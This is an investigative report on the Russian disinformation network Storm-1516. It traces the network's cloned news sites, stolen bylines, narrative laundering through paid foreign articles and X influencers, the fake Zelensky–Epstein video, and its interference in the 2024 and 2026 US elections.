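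The France-Soir clone carried the byline of Victor Cousin, a journalist at *Le Parisien*. Huet and colleagues found that, since June 2025, the operators had also used the names of eight other journalists, each from a different French outlet. In Hungary, a fake Euronews site put a real reporter's name on a claim that opposition leader Péter Magyar had called Donald Trump a "senile grandpa" (Euronews, 2026).

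The forgers sometimes get details wrong. A clone of the *Daily Express* claimed that Merz had injured an airport worker while flying his private plane, but it credited the article to Deirdre Durkan-Simonds, who writes for the rival *Daily Mail*.

The thefts can do lasting damage to the journalists. Robert Schmidt, a freelance reporter, told Maldita.es (2026) that a source for a story about Belarus had hesitated to work with him because of a Storm-1516 article under his name. He doesn't know how many other sources stayed silent for the same reason. Daly reports in *Fake News Flooding Europe?* that Audrey Parmentier is seeking legal action over an article that used her name. It reported the suicide of an invented surgeon who was supposedly about to expose Brigitte Macron.

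#### How much of the hijacking is Storm-1516's

NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that this tactic grew by 850 percent in a year. Both that figure and NewsGuard's count of 906 fake reports cover Russian disinformation in general, so neither measures Storm-1516 alone.

Matryoshka probably accounts for a large part of the growth. It had already impersonated 75 other media and government organisations before it impersonated NewsGuard, according to NewsGuard's *Russia's Latest Target*. Huet and colleagues counted 57 Matryoshka videos against France and Germany in the first two months of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025. Storm-1516 released only four false claims about the two countries in those two months. Videos and claims are different units, but any count of individual fakes would mostly reflect Matryoshka's output. Its videos usually spread much less than Storm-1516's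 stories, so these counts are weak evidence of which operation matters more.

### The Baltic campaign of August 2026

These operations are also hard to tell apart in a more recent case. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes four false stories about Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania that X accounts linked to Storm-1516 started or helped to spread between 30 July and 17 August. DFRLab thinks the stories were meant to weaken international trust in the three countries' ability to defend themselves and support Ukraine. Two of the four campaigns used clones of reputable outlets.

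Two fakes from that summer match this description and may well be the ones DFRLab meant. One was a video with the Euronews logo, which claimed that a Ukrainian soldier had shot dead three NATO soldiers and then himself during Baltic Trust 26, a real military exercise held in Latvia from 3 to 14 August. The makers added false narration and captions to genuine footage of the exercise, according to Polskie Radio's *Latvia debunks fake video alleging Ukrainian soldier killed NATO troops* (2026).

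The other fake was a website that imitated the Brussels news outlet EUobserver. It claimed that the Estonian president, Alar Karis, and his Lithuanian counterpart, Gitanas Nausėda, were tied to Epstein's trafficking network, as ta3's *Falošní mŕtvi vojaci NATO či väzby na Epsteina* (2026) reported from a study by the London company Refute. The video plays on fear of the war and of Ukrainians, while the article alleges the kind of personal scandal that Storm-1516 has used against Macron and Zelensky.

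DFRLab's attribution to Storm-1516 is based on the accounts and the cloning. The cloning is weak evidence because Matryoshka and Doppelganger do it too, and a fake Euronews video would fit Matryoshka's methods particularly well. The accounts are better evidence because one of those that introduced the Baltic falsehoods, ROYALMRBADNEWS, had spread the story about nuclear waste in Armenia a year earlier. Even so, Storm-1516 could have distributed some of the four stories without making them.

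The Latvian armed forces denied the shooting on 14 August, the last day of the exercise, and Euronews confirmed that it had not made the video. An English version still got 182,000 views on X within days. Refute found that the claim kept circulating in several languages until 6 September and had reached more than 1.85 million people by then, though this figure probably counts views rather than individual people.

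## How a planted story spreads and its origin is hidden

Storm-1516's operators get other outlets and accounts to repeat a planted story, a practice called narrative laundering. Otherwise, a video on an unknown YouTube channel would reach almost nobody, and the few people who found it would have little reason to trust it.

Linvill and Warren divide the process into placement, layering and integration, the standard stages of money laundering. A drug dealer, for example, deposits cash in a bank, moves it between accounts until it is hard to trace, and then spends it as if it were ordinary income.

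In the placement stage, the operators publish an invented claim in a form people can link to, usually a video with a forged document. In layering, they cite that link in articles and posts that look like separate sources but all depend on the same video. In integration, real people and more credible sources repeat the claim, mostly without knowing where it began.

Integration is difficult because professional newsrooms tend to check such stories. The operators avoided this problem by using DC Weekly, which looked like a mainstream American outlet and published whatever they wanted. Linvill and Warren call this "constructed integration". Huet and colleagues describe cloned news sites that now serve much the same purpose.

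### VIGINUM's account of the chain

VIGINUM traced how the 77 operations it studied spread. It uses "laundering" more narrowly than Linvill and Warren do, only for articles in foreign media, and treats the first post, later amplification and pickup by outsiders as separate steps.

#### The first post

In 45 of the 77 operations, including all of the first 17, the story began on an account that the operators used only for that story. Three of the accounts, all on YouTube and used in September 2023, were created on the same day a year earlier, so the operators probably bought them from one supplier. In several cases the operators later deleted the account or made it private, which makes the account harder to investigate.

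The network sometimes posted the same video on two platforms. In February 2024, a supposed whistleblower claimed on TikTok that Pfizer vaccine tests had killed 40 Ukrainian children. The video appeared on YouTube a day later, with a complaint that platforms kept deleting it. A second copy keeps the story online if one platform removes it, and the complaint makes any removal look like censorship.

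The operators can also pretend that somebody else posted first. In May 2024 they released a video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning a mannequin of Donald Trump, and added the branding of a Ukrainian Telegram channel. The Clemson team pointed out in Lawfare that the men wore masks and no unit badges and that the video showed no landmarks, which left investigators with little to work from.

The operators relied less on throwaway accounts during 2024. From March they increasingly gave videos to people who already had followers, which combined placement and layering in one step. They also published at least 18 stories first through the CopyCop network, mostly from May.

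#### Paid articles in other countries

In at least half of the operations, the operators had an article about the story published abroad, mostly in Africa or the Middle East. They often picked a country that suited the claim. On 29 July 2024, a throwaway YouTube account falsely accused Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister, of using sexual services on a trip to Nigeria. A Nigerian news site carried the story the next day, and from 31 July other accounts cited that site, which made the story look like local reporting to their followers.

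The outlets don't have to know whom they are working for. At least seven articles had a label such as "sponsored" or "promoted". The news site The South African admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to publish the false claim that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. VIGINUM is highly confident that the operators pay the other outlets too. The outlets often delete an article once someone exposes it, but by then others have quoted it.

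This step was still in use in 2026. gnidaproject lists ten false stories about Armenia from December 2025 to March 2026, and each had an article in a Turkish-language outlet. Nine involved Okay Deprem, whom the team describes as a Russian propagandist of Turkish origin. The tenth was published under the name of a nonexistent journalist, "Aziz Yerganian".

Of the eight stories about France in the same list, seven relied on fake websites. The eighth, about a supposed leak of 200 French service members' names, appeared on the real France-Soir, which cited an obscure Algerian site. Perhaps the operators find it easier to place articles in Turkey than in France.

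#### Amplification and pickup

VIGINUM counted seven ways the operators then spread a story. They have posted stories in the comment sections of at least five British and American news sites, including the *Daily Mail* and Fox News, where NewsGuard found at least 194 fake users. After a video appeared accusing NATO soldiers of raping a woman in Germany, someone claiming to be the victim told the story on Reddit and answered readers' questions for several days. The CopyCop sites, pro-Russian commentators and foreign accounts on X repeat almost all the stories, and a regular group of Telegram channels spreads them to Russian speakers.

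Russian embassies and state media often repeat the story later. VIGINUM thinks most of them do so because the story suits them, without a request from the operators, though it can't rule out some coordination. A report on RT is therefore weak evidence that anyone at RT knew about the fake in advance.

A planted story can now spread very quickly. Alethea's *AI Risk Management Platform Uncovers Russian Influence Operation* gives a timeline for a fake story from October 2025 about Zelensky's supposed offshore dealings. After appearing on X and Truth Social, the story reached Reddit, Minds and Patriots.Win, all within 16 minutes. Ordinary users may have shared it between sites, since posting a link takes only seconds.

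### The Cartier receipt

The supposed Cartier intern's video reportedly came from her Instagram account, but that account was private by the time the story spread, so people had to rely on the copy that appeared on YouTube on 30 September 2023.

Layering started on 2 October, when NetAfrique, a French-language site in Burkina Faso, published an article. Within hours, at least four more African sites had published the story, all with the video as their only evidence. The first English version appeared in The Nation, a Nigerian newspaper that listed it among its sponsored content. Readers who followed a link from social media would not have seen that listing.

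DC Weekly published its version on 3 October, before most of the layering, so the three stages don't always happen in order. On the same day, an X account called Woke Martin mentioned The Nation's story about a dozen times in replies to right-leaning influencers. The account had posted nothing before that week, and all 306 of its followers were empty profiles. One of the influencers, Lord Bebo, shared the story the next day, and his post got nearly 750,000 views. He may have seen the story somewhere else, but the timing suggests that the replies prompted him to share it.

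Real users began to share the story in large numbers on 4 October. A post by an account called Megatron, which named The Nation as its source, got ten thousand reposts. Over that day and the next, more than three dozen Russian news outlets ran the story and also cited The Nation. On 5 October the Russian embassy in London posted a link to the Nigerian article, sharing a claim that had probably begun in Russia as news from Nigeria.

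Integration only partly succeeded. Many people passed the story on, but *Newsweek* published a fact-check on 5 October, and Linvill and Warren found no genuine American outlet that carried it. They also thought the story improbable from the start, because Zelenska could hardly have gone shopping unnoticed during such a public visit. According to the summary of *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters*, she was in Canada on the day of the supposed shopping trip.

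The same summary reports that the story briefly made up 11 percent of online conversation about the Zelenskys. It's hard to judge this figure without knowing how long "briefly" was, and it may include posts that debunked the story. Clemson's researchers found that another of the operation's stories, about the supposed murder of the Egyptian journalist Mohammed Al-Alawi, appeared in 35 percent of X posts containing the word "Zelensky" during the story's first 48 hours.

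### The two yachts

The witness in the yacht story called himself Shahzad Nasir and claimed to work for Emirates 24/7, a Dubai news outlet. Steven Lee Myers, who covers disinformation for *The New York Times*, said in On the Media's *Russia's Network of Ghost Journalists* that he doubts Nasir exists. In the only video on his YouTube channel, Nasir presented purchase agreements as proof that Boris and Serhiy Shefir had bought the yachts Lucky Me and My Legacy for Zelensky, their associate.

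VIGINUM dates the story's first post to 23 November 2023, but Linvill and Warren list an article from 21 November in an online publication called The Islander. VERIFY, an American fact-checking service, found that this article cited Nasir's video. The video was therefore probably online by 21 November, and VIGINUM may have dated a later copy.

The Islander had much closer ties to Russia than the Nigerian newspaper in the Cartier case. VIGINUM links it to Chay Bowes, an Irish journalist who has worked for RT and lives in Russia. The Senegalese site Senenews published the story on 23 November, and DC Weekly followed on 24 November. A 27 November post on X got 4.2 million views. Its author wrote that The Islander had reported the purchase, so most people who saw the post had no reason to look for Nasir.

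#### How it reached Congress

The story was easy to disprove, since both yacht brokers told VERIFY that the boats were still for sale. The fact-checks listed in Swann's PolitiFact article began on 1 December, but by then the story had spread widely. Congress was debating further aid to Ukraine at the time. Mind.ua's *Russian propaganda spread the fake that Zelenskyy had bought two yachts* reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, referred to the story in a post attacking anyone who voted for that aid.

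In December JD Vance complained on Steve Bannon's podcast about the cost of the war. He asked whether the money was meant to let "one of Zelenskyy's ministers" buy "a bigger yacht". He did not mention the Shefirs, Nasir or the price, and the fake had not accused a minister. The timing makes it much more likely that he had heard the story in some form than that he was using a yacht as a general symbol of corruption, and so many retellings would explain the missing details. The historian Timothy Snyder also said that Vance's remark drew on the fake when he testified to the House in April 2024 (Snyder (2024)).

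Evidence from another Republican senator, Thom Tillis, doesn't depend on Vance's wording. Tillis told reporters that Zelensky had to rebut the yacht story in person at a meeting with members of Congress, according to Raw Story's *Zelensky had to smack down debunked conspiracy theories at Capitol Hill meeting*. In February 2024 he complained on the Senate floor about people who had heard that the aid would pay for oligarchs' yachts.

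When a politician repeats a fake, propagandists also gain a new source to cite. The U.S.-Ukraine Foundation's *An alarming case study of Russia propaganda* describes a false claim that started on a pro-Russian website in Turkey and reached an American lawmaker through MSN, Microsoft's news site. Russian state media then cited the lawmaker as proof of it. The claim may not have come from Storm-1516, but the same could happen with any of the network's stories.

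### The influencers on X

In 2023 Woke Martin had to approach influencers one reply at a time. The operators now rely on a group of X accounts that regularly share their stories. The most active, Johnny Midnight, had published almost 60 of the fabricated stories and had more than 630,000 followers when Bloomberg investigated, according to Meduza. X later banned the account for a week. Since February 2024 it has had a paid blue checkmark, which makes its posts more visible.

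Johnny Midnight helped spread almost 60 of the fake stories, a little under a third of Bloomberg's total. Nobody has publicly identified Johnny Midnight's owner, who could be one of the operators, a paid contractor or a volunteer.

#### What is known about payment

There is direct evidence of payment for only a few of these people, although the podcast summary calls them "paid influencers". The clearest case is AlphaFox78, an American account. Its owner admitted that Simeon Boikov, the pro-Russian activist in Sydney, had paid him $100 to post a fake video about Haitian voters. Boikov had paid him about ten times, at first for memes and later for political material. VIGINUM thinks other accounts with a similar posting pattern are probably paid too, which is plausible, but one owner's admission is weak evidence that payment is common across the network.

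Some people may spread the stories without being paid. Daniel Gugger, whom gnidaproject considers probably the biggest distributor of Storm-1516 material in German, told the broadcaster NDR that he got it from Raphael Machado and was not paid. Machado leads Nova Resistência, a Brazilian group allied with Alexander Dugin's movement. Gugger has an obvious reason to deny taking money, but someone who agrees with the message may be willing to spread it for free.

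gnidaproject had earlier traced some of Gugger's material to Boikov. A single influencer may therefore have more than one supplier, and removing one of them would not necessarily cut him off.

#### Who knows what they are spreading

Boikov and Machado passed material to other people, so they must have known that someone was organising its distribution. AlphaFox78's owner knew he was being paid to post. None of this proves they knew that a particular video was fake or that Russian intelligence might be behind it, although they could reasonably have wondered.

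Linvill and Warren concluded in 2023 that most of the influencers who repeated the stories were probably unaware of their origin. That seems right for someone who shared the Cartier story once, but less convincing for accounts that have posted such material for years. Whoever runs Johnny Midnight has published dozens of stories that turned out to be false, and either knows roughly what these stories are or doesn't care.

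The network can also fool outside organisations. Myers told On the Media that the Middle East Monitor, a non-profit in London, had reported the invented murder of Al-Alawi as fact.

#### The same accounts' work for Rybar and Rostec

Johnny Midnight and other accounts in the group also post material that has little to do with Storm-1516's usual scandals. OpenAI reported in early 2026 that someone linked to the pro-war channel Rybar had used ChatGPT to write social media posts. gnidaproject connects some of this text to Johnny Midnight and three other accounts in the network. Unless the accounts copied the text, their owners were getting ready-made posts from outside.

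The ChatGPT user had also asked for a translation of a list of services that Rybar could offer to clients, including "a network of amplifiers". OpenAI's findings show that somebody around Rybar saw amplification as a service to sell, but they don't establish that these amplifiers were the accounts Storm-1516 uses.

The material linked to Rostec, the state arms conglomerate, looks like corporate publicity. In January 2026 the network promoted a message from Tina Kandelaki, a media executive whose husband works for Rostec's head. Another campaign praised the Russian factories seized from the Danish company Rockwool for donating 600 million roubles to the war effort. Sources told the Russian outlet The Bell that Rostec essentially controls the company that now manages them.

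The network also pushed three advertisements for Russian attack drones between January and May 2026. gnidaproject traced them to "Stalin's Falcons", apparently a recruitment brand for the drone manufacturer Alabuga. A marketing agency had contacted a writer for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and said its client wanted to reach English speakers. The agency may have approached the X accounts in the same way. This makes it somewhat more likely that someone who controls part of the network works for several clients, though a single office in Moscow could still coordinate all of it.

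### Where the chain breaks

Many planted stories go almost nowhere. Linvill and Warren estimated how many English-language posts each of their twelve stories produced:

| Invented story, August–December 2023 | Posts, at least |
|---|---|
| Prince Andrew abused children in Ukraine | 40,000 |
| Zelensky secretly owned two yachts | 40,000 |
| Zelenska spent $1.1 million at Cartier | 20,000 |
| Ukraine supplied weapons to Hamas | 6,000 |
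| Zelenska's foundation trafficked children | 4,000 |
| The US was preparing a refuge for Zelensky | 2,000 |
| Zelensky insulted allies in a leaked phone call | 850 |
| NATO soldiers assaulted a woman in Germany | 250 |
| Zelensky and Alexander Soros made a toxic waste deal | 200 |
| Ukraine planned to attack the German embassy in Kyiv | 160 |
| A man who murdered Swedish football fans had fought for Azov | 35 |
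| An American charity harvested Ukrainian soldiers' organs | 25 |

Linvill and Warren write that most of the stories were shared thousands of times, but half of them have minimum counts below 1,000. The counts leave out other languages, so they may undercount shares of stories aimed at Germany or France. The latest stories also had only a week or two to spread before the report came out.

All twelve stories went through foreign news sites and DC Weekly, so those steps can't explain why some spread more widely than others. The organ-harvesting story appeared in Ghana and Nigeria and on a pro-Russian site, but produced only a few dozen English posts. The yacht and Cartier stories, which spread more widely, each had at least one post with around a million views or more. Tara Reade, an American commentator who contributes to RT, shared the embassy and NATO stories, but her posts got only about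 21,000 and 3,600 views.

A story therefore seems to need a large relay to spread. But the relay may not be the only cause of its success, because influencers choose stories they expect their followers to like, and some of the stories that failed may have been less appealing.

#### Early exposure

A fast denial from someone with direct knowledge can also stop a story. This worked at first against Al-Alawi's August 2023 story about the sale of a villa in an Egyptian resort development. The Nigerian newspaper Punch carried it as a paid article, and Russian state television reported it a little over a week after the video appeared. Then a member of the family that owned the development wrote on X that there had been no such sale, and the story died down.

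The operators revived the villa story in December by claiming that Al-Alawi had been murdered. A researcher told Myers that the operators had never brought a character back. For the new story to work, people only had to believe that a journalist had died after writing about the villa, even if they doubted the villa story itself. Egypt's interior ministry took several days to deny the murder, and by then the claim had spread widely.

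Most corrections arrive too late. The first fact-check Swann lists for the yacht story came four days after the post that drew 4.2 million views, and *Newsweek* published its article on Cartier a day after mass sharing began. Removing the original doesn't help much either once there are copies. YouTube deleted a recording of the supposed phone call between Zelensky and his wife, but it reappeared on other web pages.

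#### Uninterested readers

Even promotion by the influencer network doesn't guarantee an audience. The network promoted REST Media, a supposedly independent analysis site with links to Rybar, for months after the site appeared in mid-2025. According to gnidaproject, most of REST Media's articles got fewer than a thousand views, and the site closed in March 2026.

Readers can also reject planted articles. In early 2026 several right-wing outlets in the United States and the German-speaking countries published articles by "Istvan Toth", supposedly a Hungarian journalist, who attacked Ukraine and the EU's leadership. gnidaproject thinks he is probably invented. The articles drew little interest, and most responses were hostile. One reader looked forward to the departure of the "Goulash-Putin", meaning Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister.

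## The fake Zelensky–Epstein email video of March 2026

Around 6 March 2026, a video "investigation" appeared online about Centrocast, supposedly a casting agency that had trafficked Ukrainian minors for Jeffrey Epstein. Epstein, an American financier and convicted sex offender, died in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. To tie the agency to Volodymyr Zelensky, the video's makers claimed it had worked with Kvartal 95, the comedy studio he co-founded before he became Ukraine's president. Posts about the video linked to a newly created website called "Epstein Files Database".

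These details come from gnidaproject, which lists the video among Storm-1516's campaigns. The team's entry is short and does not name a witness, a narrator or the account that first posted the video. No fuller report is available.

The accusation against Zelensky was indirect. Viewers had to believe that Centrocast trafficked children and worked with his old studio, and then hold him responsible for both. That makes the story harder to disprove than the Bugatti story, which a dealer could check against its sales records.

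### Matching the video to Bloomberg's findings

Bloomberg also counted a story about Zelensky and Epstein among Storm-1516's fakes, but Meduza's summary describes it only as a claim that the two men had ties. Bloomberg probably meant the Centrocast video, since gnidaproject's list of campaigns from December 2025 to March 2026 has no other Epstein story about Zelensky. However, Bloomberg was still counting in April, when other fakes on the theme were circulating, including AI-generated images that social media users shared as security-camera footage of the two men (Thomas, 2026, *Fake footage allegedly shows Zelenskyy's friendship with Jeffrey Epstein*).

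Bloomberg's investigation reportedly also found that the video relied on a forged email and got 2.9 million views on X. Neither detail is in Meduza's summary or in the summary of *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters*, and gnidaproject does not mention an email. Nobody seems to have published the email's text, so its supposed sender, recipient and date are unknown. A forged email would fit the network's habits, since a month earlier the network had invented messages between Epstein and Jean-Luc Brunel, a French modelling agent, for a story about Emmanuel Macron.

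### How it spread

No published account traces the video from its first post to its millions of views. For a fake released a day earlier, about Telegram founder Pavel Durov visiting Epstein's Paris home, gnidaproject found that most posts linked to one short YouTube video. For the Centrocast story, it recorded only the website and no article in a foreign news outlet, unlike for the Armenian stories in the same update. The operators may therefore have skipped that stage and gone straight from their own website to social media.

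The 2.9 million views could belong to one post or to several added together, though one or two successful posts would be enough. A June 2025 post by Jim Ferguson, a former Brexit Party candidate in Britain, about Zelensky's supposed purchase of a Dubai apartment got about 2 million views, and another account's post got about 1.5 million. Those figures come from *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, by Schemes, an investigative unit of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. There is no public evidence that Johnny Midnight, the network's most active distributor and so an obvious suspect, shared the Epstein video.

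There is also no record of whether X labelled or removed the video. According to the podcast summary, fewer than 20 percent of the fakes Bloomberg identified carried a community note, a correction that users write and rate and X shows under a post. At that rate the video probably had no note, though a post with millions of views is more likely to get one than an obscure post.

No politician or established news outlet is known to have repeated the Centrocast story. But several had already made a similar accusation against Zelensky.

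### The accusation before the video

The US Justice Department published its largest batch of Epstein files on 30 January 2026. Four days later, the Russian state news agency TASS ran a report headlined *Epstein's files mention Zelensky in connection with human trafficking from Ukraine*. The report was based on a 2024 email whose author and recipient were concealed. According to TASS, the author accused Zelensky of trafficking women and children and suggested that he might have been associated with Brunel.

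On 20 February TASS published another article on the subject, by Viktor Medvedchuk, the former leader of a pro-Russian party that Ukraine has banned. He wrote that Zelensky and his wife had supplied people to Epstein. The fact-checking site Veridica reported in *FAKE NEWS* that Romanian outlets or users had picked up the accusation from Russian state media, and the Bulgarian news site Fakti put it in a headline.

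ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, also found more than 15,000 posts within 48 hours of the January release claiming that Russia had been "saving Ukrainian children" from an Epstein-linked network. ISD sees such claims as an effort to distract from Russia's own deportation of Ukrainian children, for which the International Criminal Court indicted Vladimir Putin in 2023. This gives Russian propagandists a reason to accuse Ukraine of child trafficking rather than ordinary corruption, which would also embarrass Zelensky.

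By March, many people had already come across the claim that Zelensky was in the Epstein files. The video added a named agency and a website that seemed to hold the evidence. The earlier claims make the video's influence hard to measure, because someone who believed the accusation in April could have heard it from TASS.

#### The disputed 2024 email

Ukrinform's *Epstein files* describes the email cited by TASS as fabricated, mainly because Russian media published neither a screenshot nor a link. *In Epstein's Files, Volodymyr Zelenskyy Has A Different Avatar 'Linked' To Corruption*, from the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, describes it as an anonymous email in the Justice Department's files, but this is weak confirmation because the article presents the email as something TASS had highlighted.

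Even if the document were in the archive, it would prove little. It dates from 2024, when Epstein had been dead for about five years and Brunel for two, so it cannot be part of their correspondence. Fact Crescendo, citing Reuters, noted in *No Evidence Zelensky Visited Epstein's Island* that the files may contain unverified and even fabricated material. An anonymous accusation sent to investigators, for example, could be in the archive and still be false.

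This email is separate from the one in the March video. Storm-1516's operators could have copied it or written something new, but nobody outside the operation can tell without the text of the email in the video.

### Checking the claim against the real files

Meduza writes that fact-checkers have debunked Zelensky's supposed ties to Epstein. They seem to have checked the general accusation rather than this video. gnidaproject links to fact-checks of several other campaigns in its list, including the one about Macron and Epstein, but not to any for Centrocast.

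The most useful check is Lead Stories' *TASS Report FALSELY Claims Zelensky Is Child Trafficker In Epstein Files* (Payne, 2026). Payne searched the Justice Department's online library on 22 April, almost seven weeks after the video appeared, and found Zelensky's name in 39 documents, none of which connected him with the trafficking of women and children. In February, Ukrinform had reported at least 24 mentions, mostly in emailed news headlines and articles. Euronews also looked through the files and found no credible evidence that Zelensky and Epstein had ever met.

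If the forged email was in the library and named Zelensky as a trafficker, Payne's search should have found it, but it didn't. A name search can miss documents, though, because Zelensky's surname has several English spellings and scanned pages may not be fully searchable. The search would also have missed an email that mentioned only Centrocast or Kvartal 95, and nobody appears to have published a search for those names. Still, the video's makers sent people to a website of unknown ownership, when a link to the email in the official library would have proved it was there. There is no good reason to think the email is in the government's files.

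#### What the files contain about Ukraine

The forgers could draw on real emails in the Epstein archive. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine appears in the latest Epstein files* describes emails about two Kyiv modelling agencies, Linea 12 Models and L-Models. A person whose name the Justice Department redacted told Epstein that the agencies were the best in the city. In October 2010 Masha Manyuk, who runs Linea 12, wrote to Brunel about sending a Ukrainian model to New York, and Brunel forwarded the exchange to Epstein. Manyuk says that it was a standard business letter, that none of her models were chosen for the trip and that she did not know Epstein.

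Zelensky comes up in a different context. Epstein discussed the 2019 Ukrainian election with Miroslav Lajčák, then Slovakia's foreign minister, who doubted that Zelensky was "capable" of running the country. In June 2019, someone whose name is also redacted wrote that he was "visiting Zelensky this Thursday".

None of these emails shows Zelensky doing anything for Epstein. But someone who vaguely remembers headlines about Epstein, Kyiv agencies and Zelensky could easily find the Centrocast story plausible. Whether or not the forgers had read the emails, a casting agency was a clever choice because it resembles the modelling agencies in the real files and a television studio would naturally work with one.

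### Why the Epstein files suit a forger

The January release contained more than 3 million pages, over 2,000 videos and 180,000 images, according to Fortune (2026). Reading the pages at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 17 years. Almost everyone therefore learns what is in the files from someone else, usually through a screenshot or a short video, so a forger only has to imitate the screenshot.

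People were also eager for such material. SpaceDaily carried a news agency report about AI-generated images that showed Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, as a child with Epstein. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones shared one such image in a post that got more than 1.5 million views. Mamdani's mother, the film-maker Mira Nair, is mentioned in a 2009 email in the files, which gave the fakes a genuine starting point. Full Fact pointed out in *Pictures of a young Zohran Mamdani with Jeffrey Epstein aren’t real* that Mamdani would have been 18 that year, much older than the child in the pictures.

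#### Redactions and missing pages

The Justice Department blacked out many names, so anyone can claim to know whose they are. In October 2026 an X user claimed that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had written a real email to Epstein that was signed off "Love ya". The sender's name was redacted, and Lead Stories found no evidence that Rubio had written it. This kind of fake is especially hard to refute because the document is genuine and only the government can see the redacted name.

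Gaps in the archive also help forgers, because anyone who wants to believe in a forged email can explain its absence from the library by saying that the government is still hiding it. Congress had ordered the department to publish everything by 19 December 2025, but the first batch included more than 500 completely blacked-out pages, according to The Insider. After the January release, the department said it had met its obligations. Some members of Congress disagreed and pointed to more than 6 million potentially relevant pages.

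#### The archive as a check on forgeries

The library also makes some fakes easier to expose, because readers can look up each file by its number. Lead Stories noted this in September 2026, when it traced a supposed Epstein video of people in cages to a horror channel on YouTube. In February, Malashenko (2026) checked a screenshot of an email in which Epstein supposedly quoted a racist remark by Donald Trump. She searched the library several times without finding the email, and noticed that its text referred to an internet domain registered months after Epstein's death.

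Few people will check a post this way while scrolling, and Storm-1516's website would have misled some of those who tried. The video linked to an "Epstein Files Database", which visitors could easily have taken for the official library or a copy of it. A forged invoice needs a believable company behind it, but here the operators could imitate the archive itself. No description of the website's contents has been published, so it is unclear how convincing it was.

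### The link to Storm-1516

gnidaproject attributes the Centrocast video to Storm-1516 without qualification. It called two videos about the Hungarian opposition in the same list only "likely" Storm-1516 campaigns, so the team was presumably more confident about this one. It did not publish its reasons.

The video does resemble the network's other work in its newly made website and its use of a controversy already in the news, which Huet and colleagues describe as typical. The network also used Epstein repeatedly. A similar "investigation" of a Hungarian opposition politician appeared three weeks after the Centrocast video, and EDMO (2026), a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, also links it to Storm-1516.

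But another Russian operation, Matryoshka, also exploited the files. Khomenko reported for United24 Media that it began spreading Epstein fakes about Macron and Ukrainian children within days of the January release. Matryoshka is a less likely source of the Centrocast video, because it put the branding of major Western outlets on its fakes, while the video apparently relied on an invented database.

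Researchers sometimes disagree about who made even typical-looking fakes. Bloomberg attributes the Dubai apartment story to Storm-1516, while Schemes uses leaked files to link it to the Social Design Agency. Bloomberg's inclusion of a Zelensky–Epstein story supports gnidaproject's attribution if both mean the same video, but Bloomberg also identified stories largely by their shared features. Storm-1516 is therefore probably the source, based on the video's resemblance to the network's other fakes and the judgement of people who know the network well. Registration or hosting records for the "Epstein Files Database" could strengthen the case, as such records have for other websites in the network, but nobody has published any.

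## Interference in United States elections, 2024 and 2026

Storm-1516 attacked Democratic candidates shortly before both the presidential election of 5 November 2024 and the congressional midterms of 3 November 2026. The 2024 campaign seems to have been larger. VIGINUM counted at least twelve operations against that election, while researchers and reporters have named three from 2026, all videos about Senate candidates.

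### The turn against Harris and Walz

After Joe Biden left the presidential race in July 2024 and Kamala Harris replaced him as the Democratic candidate, Russian propagandists took about a month to adjust. Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), published on 17 September, describes two videos that Storm-1516 released in late August and early September. One showed supposed Harris supporters attacking someone who, according to the accounts that shared the video, was a Trump rally attendee. Microsoft thinks the operators wanted to stir up racial and political tension.

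In the other video, a performer claimed that Harris had paralysed a girl in a hit-and-run in 2011. The story ran on a fake San Francisco news site that the operators had created days earlier.

Microsoft's view figures for the two videos differ slightly. Its full report gives a figure in the millions only for the staged attack video. *Russian election interference efforts focus on the Harris-Walz campaign*, a blog post the company published the same day, gives millions for each. The hit-and-run story certainly spread, but it is less clear how widely.

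Microsoft also noticed that Doppelganger and Storm-1679 began attacking Harris at about the same time. For the third presidential election in a row, all the Russian operations it tracked concentrated on the Democratic candidate in the last 90 days. Microsoft concluded that the orders came from the top of the Kremlin. That would fit what the leaked chats suggest about the Presidential Administration, but the timing is weak evidence for it. Harris had just become the candidate, so anyone who wanted to hurt the Democrats would have switched to her that month without being told. The same preference over three elections is better evidence that the operations shared a purpose, though they may not have been following the same orders.

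The fake Obama recordings about the attempt on Trump's life also date from August 2024. Microsoft's September report doesn't mention them, perhaps because it focused on Harris. It is unclear how many people heard the recordings.

#### The false abuse claim against Walz

In mid-October a man calling himself Matthew Metro claimed in a video that Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, had abused him when he was a pupil. The real Matthew Metro attended the Minnesota school where Walz had taught, but he was not the man in the video. The video reportedly reached millions of people, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI.

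Early reports called the video a deepfake, and Facta later described the accuser as a digital recreation. The database also listed it as a deepfake at first, but after further analysis now lists it as a "cheap fake", in which somebody impersonated Metro without AI. The corrected entry deserves somewhat more trust than the early reports, so the operators probably stole only Metro's identity and hired a man to play him.

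On 22 October, about a week after the video appeared, an official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) told reporters that Russian influence actors had created the false claims about Walz. According to the database, US intelligence tied the video to Storm-1516, but American officials publicly blamed only Russian actors in general. Researchers named Storm-1516 as responsible.

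### Fake evidence of illegal voting

In the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign, the operators also spread disinformation about the voting. A video that began to circulate on 24 October appeared to show a man in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. Local election officials said that day that it was fake, and ODNI, the FBI and CISA blamed Russian actors the next day.

In a video about Georgia that followed on 31 October, a man said he had come from Haiti six months earlier, already had American citizenship and was voting for Harris in more than one county. He showed what looked like several Georgia identity cards. This was the video that Simeon Boikov paid AlphaFox78's owner to post. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called it false within hours and said Russian trolls were probably responsible. The three federal agencies confirmed on 1 November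 that Russian actors had made it. In the same statement they blamed Russia for a video that accused someone connected with the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an entertainer.

The agencies issued another warning on 4 November, the day before the vote, about a fake interview alleging fraud in Arizona. Officials could respond so quickly partly because they had records to check such claims against. County officials know what their ballots look like, and state officials can check who has voted, but no one has a record that would disprove the alleged car accident in 2011.

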